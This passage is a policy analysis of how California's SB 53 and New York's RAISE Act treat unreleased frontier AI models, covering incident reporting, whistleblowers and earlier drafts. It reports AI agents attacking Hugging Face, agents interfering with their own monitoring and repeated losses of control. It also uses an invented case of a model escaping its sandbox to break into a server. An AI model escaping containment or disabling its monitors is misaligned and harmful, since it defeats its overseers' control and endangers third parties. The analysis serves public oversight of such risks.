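For an abandoned model, the five-year rule on redactions mostly affects the framework, since the company never has to publish a transparency report. If in 2027 a company redacts a paragraph about how it guards shelved weights, and explains that publishing it would help thieves, the attorney general could ask for the original in 2030. But the rule covers only what a company removes from a published document, so it doesn't require the company to keep a shelved model's test results.

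### What the yearly reports will reveal

Elected officials will receive some information about incidents each year. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The *Reports to the Legislature* list on its website had no such report in August 2026, before the first was due. DIGIT's yearly reports start in 2028.

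These reports are very unlikely to identify an abandoned model. Cal OES might write that it reviewed three incidents during the year, two of them associated with internal use. Readers couldn't tell whether those two involved abandoned models, because staff also use models that customers can buy. Cal OES might not know either, since the incident form doesn't have to identify the model. With so few incidents, the office might also leave out details that would reveal which company was responsible.

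A total of zero could mean that no company had a serious incident, or that several had one and decided it fell below the threshold. If OpenAI never reported the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026 could be missing from California's first report.

California's yearly report also covers only incidents. If a shelved model gave expert help with biological weapons in a test without hurting or deceiving anyone, it would not appear in the totals. New York's report can cover more, because DIGIT must include any information it "deems relevant to frontier model safety". DIGIT could report, for example, that six developers had assessed 40 unreleased models and considered five of them dangerous. It doesn't have to consider such figures relevant, but it could publish them without a new law as long as they didn't expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

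### What a company may not say

Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. The ban covers statements about unreleased models, but on its face it doesn't require a company to make any.

Suppose a company has shelved a frontier model because it gives expert help with biological weapons. A reporter asks about it.

| The company's answer | Does it break the ban? |
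|---|---|
| "We don't comment on unreleased models." | No |
| "Every model we sell passed our weapons tests." | Probably not, if it is true |
| "None of our models could help anyone make a biological weapon." | Yes |
| "We have no unreleased models." | Unclear |

The last answer is a lie about which models exist, but the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. The attorney general could argue that denying the model's existence misleads people about the danger it poses. That argument would be stronger if the reporter had asked specifically about dangerous models.

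California's ban on false or misleading statements isn't limited to public ones, so it also applies to what companies tell the state in confidence. A company that knew an internal model was dangerous and described it as harmless in a summary to Cal OES would be breaking the law. If the company left the model out, the summary would be misleading if it claimed to cover every internal model. Otherwise it might only be incomplete, though that could still violate the separate duty to summarize any assessment.

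Legislators added the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements late in the process, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exception protects a company that calls a model safe based on careful tests and later turns out to be wrong. Without it, companies would have more reason to say nothing about their unreleased models.

### What employees can report

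An employee may be the only person willing to tell the state about a model its developer never assessed. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement then depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists and the attorney general usually have little information about an unreleased model, so tips matter even more.

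California protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to look into the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

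- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the company has violated SB 53.

The danger test matters for abandoned models because keeping a dangerous model in storage may not violate any law. The test also covers models below the compute threshold.

Suppose a safety researcher and a software engineer both learn that their company has a model that can design a pathogen and keeps it on a poorly protected server. SB 53 protects the researcher if she tells the attorney general, because her job is to assess such risks, but it doesn't protect the engineer, whose job has nothing to do with them. He can still rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of the law. He can report the poor security as a violation if it breaks a promise in the company's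 framework, but he may have no violation to report if the company promised nothing specific.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. This matters because companies often bring in outsiders to test unreleased models. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

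SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to fire her, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give an employee who does so monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Otherwise, directors might never hear about a model that the company tested for two weeks and shelved. The company doesn't have to share a report with a director accused of wrongdoing in it.

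SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include journalists or Cal OES, even though Cal OES has a portal that accepts reports from the public. An employee who wants the law's protection would be safer going to the attorney general. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly report on such disclosures.

New York's amended law has no whistleblower section. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that most frameworks for frontier AI include whistleblower protections and lists RAISE as an exception. However, the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects people in any job who report violations or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It could protect the engineer in the example if he worked in New York.

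### What outsiders can report

In both states, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, including a safety group that tested an unreleased model or a company that the model attacked. Cal OES and DIGIT must review reports from developers, but "may" review reports from anyone else.

Outsiders also rarely know enough to file a useful report. Hugging Face could have reported the July attack right away, but it could not have told the state that an unreleased OpenAI model was behind it. An evaluator knows which model it tested, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The portals accept reports of incidents, so an evaluator who thinks a shelved model is too dangerous to keep has no incident to report.

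Officials will have to decide which reports to take seriously. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists how to sort information about AI incidents among the early choices that will shape California's approach. A practical rule would be to always review a public report that involves an unreleased model, because the state has few other ways to learn about one.

### Can the states share what they know?

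California allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. The law does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may pass on.

That omission could hinder enforcement. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for penalties, but SB 53 requires developers to send the summaries to Cal OES. If the attorney general were already investigating a company, his lawyers might count as people with a specific need to know. Otherwise, he might never see a summary that would have given him a reason to investigate.

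The New York State Senate's text is more permissive. DIGIT must consider sending both incident reports and summaries to New York's attorney general, and may send them to "other governmental entities", which would seem to include another state's government.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed sharing the reports through a platform that already exists for financial regulation. The idea has some practical appeal because DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Narayan argued that some of the most serious risks may appear before release, because labs often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

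Such a platform would help states that have no reporting law, but New York can share only what it receives, and New York's law doesn't apply to a model that a company develops and uses entirely in California. Cal OES should receive any summary about that model, but California's law doesn't clearly allow it to pass the summary to other states. The law does allow incident reports to be shared with "appropriate state agencies", but that may mean only California's agencies.

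Federal rules could also change who receives incident reports. Both states may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES might not receive a report about an incident at a California company.

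### Is the secrecy justified?

Security is the best reason for keeping the reports confidential. A summary might explain how an unreleased model got past a monitor, which would help anyone trying to do the same with another model. If it revealed that a company had shelved a model because of its biological weapons capabilities, thieves would know which weights to target.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep these summaries confidential. A failed training run can show competitors which approach to avoid, and a successful one can reveal what the company plans to sell next year. Companies may also report more honestly in confidence. If every summary were public, lawyers would probably edit them heavily, and some companies might avoid writing assessments at all. They could do so easily, because the duty covers only assessments that exist.

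However, one of SB 53's stated aims is to alert "policymakers and the public" to serious risks. If the public never sees the warnings Cal OES receives, it can't judge whether the agency responds well to them, and outside researchers can't point out mistakes in a confidential assessment. Officials may also learn less from routine filings than from an investigation. For instance, the attorney general's complaint against OpenAI alleged far more losses of control than the company had reportedly disclosed.

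Voluntary disclosures weaken the argument that publicity would make companies less honest. Anthropic has published embarrassing details about early versions of its models, and OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had interfered with their own monitoring. But both companies chose what to publish, and a company with worse news might have kept quiet.

The security argument is strong for technical details but much weaker for totals. A thief would gain little from learning that developers had assessed 40 unreleased models in a year, but legislators would learn how much of the industry's riskiest work takes place before release. DIGIT could include that number in its first report in 2028. Cal OES is not required to publish it, and its annual incident report has no obvious place for it.

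## Would earlier drafts or proposed amendments reach further?

Three earlier texts covered more of what happens inside developers' labs than the laws California and New York ended up with. They are SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024; SB 53 as it stood in July 2025; and the version of RAISE that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. Each would probably have required developers to report at least some model escapes that injured no one. Since the attack on Hugging Face, several organizations, including OpenAI, have proposed moving the law back toward this broader coverage.

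A hypothetical case helps compare the texts. A large developer spends $150 million training a model with 3×10^26 operations, partly at an office in New York. While testers are measuring its programming skills, the model finds a flaw in its sandbox, gets onto the internet and breaks into a small hosting company's server. Staff notice after six hours and shut the model down. The model hides nothing from them. Nobody is hurt, and the hosting company spends $20,000 on cleanup. A week later, the developer puts the model in permanent storage.

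Neither law, as it now stands, requires the developer to report the escape, because it injured nobody, involved no deception and cost far less than $1 billion.

### SB 1047: duties that began before training

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill imposed duties before training began. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed the June 2024 version, which defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down both the model and the training run. Also before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol naming the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown, and send a copy to a new state division.

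A company that planned a run of 4×10^26 operations and abandoned it at 20 percent would therefore have done all this already. SB 53 requires almost nothing of that company regarding that model.

"Before using" a covered model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and to put safeguards in place. Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks. These duties covered use by the developer's own staff. Read literally, they also covered testing, but a developer can't assess a model without running it, so "using" presumably began after the first tests.

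The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of them fit the invented case: a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

The developer could still have argued that the escape revealed a danger without increasing it, since the model was just as dangerous the day before. I wouldn't expect a court to accept that readily, because a model loose on somebody else's server is plainly riskier than the same model in a sandbox. But the argument gets stronger once the model is back in storage.

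The penalties were also larger. A first violation could cost up to 10 percent of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labor. For a $150 million model that is as much as $15 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

In his veto message, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom objected that the bill ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to large models doing basic tasks. He also warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. His point about deployment is reasonable for products but gives little guidance about an unreleased model, which can break into a server without being deployed anywhere.

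Newsom faced pressure from opponents of the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, and OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations registered against it.

Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about the duty to report, since OpenAI's agents did things no user had asked for and OpenAI's controls failed badly. It is much harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, thinks mandatory audits and extra precautions could have helped. But OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue, and a written protocol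 would not necessarily have changed that decision.

### SB 53 in July 2025

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, based on the recommendations of Newsom's expert working group. The 8 July text, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized it, was considerably broader than the one Newsom signed in September.

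| Subject | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries sent to Cal OES |
| Stolen or altered weights | Reportable without any harm | Only after death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or financial damage | Only after death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
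| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, whatever their size | Frontier models only |

The change in the table's top row matters most for a shelved model. Under the July text, a developer that assessed the risk of letting its staff use a model would have had to publish the assessment, even if it then abandoned the model. The developer could have set its own publication schedule and redacted trade secrets and security details. The public would still have had a regular source of information about models it could not use, which the enacted law does not provide.

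In the invented case, the July text would probably have required a report within 15 days, but only because of the $20,000 bill. Loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. If the model had broken in without costing anyone money, the developer would not have had to report on that ground. If the model had copied its own weights to the server, the developer would probably have had to report that even without a financial loss, because the clause on weights covered "exfiltration" and did not require a person to carry it out.

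The July text also defined a large developer by computing power alone, at least until 2027. A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence would have had all the duties of a large developer once it began a large enough training run, even if it had no revenue.

The committee's September analysis lists the move to confidential summaries and the new requirement of actual harm as changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it does not attribute either change to a particular group. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

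The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected, complaining that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the information without "ironclad safeguards."

Supporters of the wider text worried most about stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag" because it happens before anyone is injured. This is a strong argument against waiting for harm, since the state's best chance to warn hospitals comes before a patient has died.

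Some changes broadened the bill. The enacted law requires the framework to describe a review before extensive internal use, and its incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. The July text had neither provision. Newsom seems to have regarded the result as modest. ARI quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### RAISE as Hochul signed it

New York's December text defined "deploy" differently. In the State Senate's bill, the word meant "to use a frontier model or to make" one available to others, so a company deployed a model when its own staff used it. Gluck notes that the exceptions covered training, developing and evaluating the model, and complying with the law.

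That one verb, "use", would have changed the position of a model that engineers work with for seven months and customers never see. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* sets out what a large developer had to do before deploying:

- write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and send it to the state;
- keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, until five years after deployment ended;
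- put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York could therefore have forbidden a company to use a dangerous model internally, which neither SB 53 nor the current RAISE Act allows.

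This definition made an exception for evaluation, so a model that the developer only tested and then shelved did not count as deployed. But the bill also required developers to report safety incidents, which included a model acting on its own, an escape of weights or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Bill Richling, a spokesperson for the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

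This wording avoids the weakness in SB 1047 because the escape only had to provide evidence of a higher risk, not increase the risk itself. In the invented case it probably provided that evidence, because the developer learned that its sandbox did not hold and that the model would attack a stranger's server. The developer could reply that breaking into one small company is poor evidence of an ability to kill 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The strength of that reply depends on what else the tests showed.

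The developer could also have argued that it had to disclose only incidents affecting deployed models. The text required disclosure of each incident "affecting the frontier model", and the preceding subdivisions were mostly about models a company deploys, so "the" model could mean a deployed one. The definition of critical harm weakens that argument, since it covered a developer's creation and storage of a model as well as its release.

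The duties in the December text were apparently in effect for only about a week. Counsel Stack's copy gives an effective date of 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March.

Hochul had asked for California's wording as a whole, and the New York State Senate's amendment included California's requirement of death or bodily injury. No public argument specifically for that requirement seems to have been decisive. The amendment also strengthened New York's law in some ways. It added internal-use summaries, which the December text lacked, and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, it removed language that limited liability to harms that were a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

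The table shows how the invented case comes out under each text.

| Text | Must the developer report the escape? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Probably, within 72 hours | "demonstrably increases the risk" |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Probably, within 15 days | "damage to rights in money or property" |
| SB 53 as enacted | No | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| RAISE, December 2025 | Probably, within 72 hours | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" |
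| RAISE as amended | No | "causing death or bodily injury" |

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53, a year after lobbying against it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes it as the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI made two requests in a LinkedIn post:

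- Developers should have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation.
- The law should require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

OpenAI defined the serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and also "compromise the third party's confidential information", although the word "could" seems to include failed attempts. The invented escape would qualify if the hosting company's server held confidential files, but probably not if it held only public web pages. A model that copied itself onto a server its developer rented, or switched off its developer's monitoring as OpenAI's own agents did in October, would not qualify, because no third party's security is involved.

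It is also unclear what companies would tell the state. A company could fulfil a duty to monitor its models, catch one breaking into a server, and not report it. Legislators would have to add such incidents to the list of reportable ones to close the gap that the July attack exposed.

OpenAI could benefit from the proposal. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of extra staff and monitoring could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers,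 but this would exempt a well-funded laboratory without revenue.

### Wiener, the researchers and Congress

Wiener has defended his original bill since the attack, and on 3 September he joined other legislators, including the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, in calling for frontier companies to slow down. Mission Local's account of his position mentions no new bill to amend SB 53. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported in November that he had won Nancy Pelosi's seat, so another state legislator will have to carry any amendment.

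*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, makes the most direct proposal on unreleased models. It recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents "during training, evaluation, and internal use". Almost any version of that rule would require a developer to report the invented escape. GovAI also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and rules about what data developers must preserve. The preservation rules would help with a shelved model, because a developer can currently delete the model's logs unless it has promised to keep them.

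GovAI reports that OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face attack. It argues that a wider reporting duty is not enough by itself, because the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons.

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and others, is less specific about unreleased models. Its summary recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The last recommendation largely concerns internal use, because a company would probably use such a system for its own research before selling it. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, so the report may have some influence on how the state carries out the law.

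*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a different gap. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A state would not learn of such a worm from frontier laboratories' reports, however broadly legislators defined an incident.

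Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Those audits could reveal that a company skipped its promised checks on an internal model. In Congress, Representative Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) copies most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but does not require death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control, so the invented escape would count. If Congress overrode the states' incident rules, the effect on unreleased models would depend on whether the federal definition resembled this one or California's.

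### What New York could do without a new law

Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, DIGIT may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. The examples, which are expressly not exhaustive, are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

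DIGIT could try to use this power to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody. A developer would object that the legislature had replaced a broad definition of safety incidents with one that requires death or injury, and that an agency cannot undo that choice. New York courts sometimes strike down agency rules for making policy that belongs to the legislature. The examples in Section 1429 also support the developer's objection a little, because none concerns a new kind of incident.

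A more cautious rule would have a better chance. DIGIT could keep the definition of a critical safety incident and require more detail in the internal-use summaries, such as how many models the company assessed, how many it has since shelved, and whether any got out of a test environment. A developer that has assessed the risk must already send a summary, so the rule would add to an existing document. It would not reach a company that had assessed nothing, or any model with no connection to New York.

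Section 1429 sets no deadline and does not oblige DIGIT to add any requirements at all.

### The case for narrow duties

Narrow duties avoid some of the problems with the broader ones in the older texts. Neither SB 1047 nor the December version of RAISE had an exception for tests designed to provoke misbehavior. If testers tempted a model to escape and it did, the developer might have had to decide within 72 hours whether the result was evidence of increased risk. The evaluation exception in the enacted laws keeps this problem from discouraging tests, at least where the misbehavior is deception.

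Broad duties can also produce many reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and get around some control in one task out of 100,000. That would be ten incidents a day, or 3,650 a year. Most would be trivial, but RAISE as passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, so a cautious lawyer would report anything doubtful. These reports would add to the routine filings that already worry the Reason Foundation, which prefers rules based on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks.

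The trade groups also objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. The 72-hour deadline in the older texts would have been even harder to meet.

These are good reasons to draft a wider duty carefully, but weaker reasons to wait for an injury. The law can keep an exception for staged tests and still require developers to report accidental escapes. A developer can send a short first report and amend it later, as California already allows. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

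The volume of reports also depends on what counts as a reportable incident. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that SB 53 regulated when it passed. If each lost control of its agents 80 times in a year, roughly the number Attorney General Bonta alleges for OpenAI, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small office could read that many short statements, but it would need staff who understood them and could tell which to pursue.

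The Reason Foundation's preference for demonstrated risks may even be a reason for wider reporting. Demonstrating a risk requires evidence, and an escape that hurts nobody provides some with very little harm. Woodside defends transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" for this reason. A report does not stop a company from training, testing or using its model, so a false alarm mostly means extra paperwork.

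The smallest useful amendment would probably be the one in Trahan's bill, which drops the words about death and injury. But those words currently limit which incidents count as "loss of control", a term no legislature has defined. Without them, a developer might have to report a model in a sealed simulation that spent 90 seconds ignoring an order to stop. A legislature that removed the harm condition would need to replace it, for instance with a requirement that the model reach a system its developer had not authorized it to use. The hypothetical escape would meet that test as soon as the model got into the hosting company's server.
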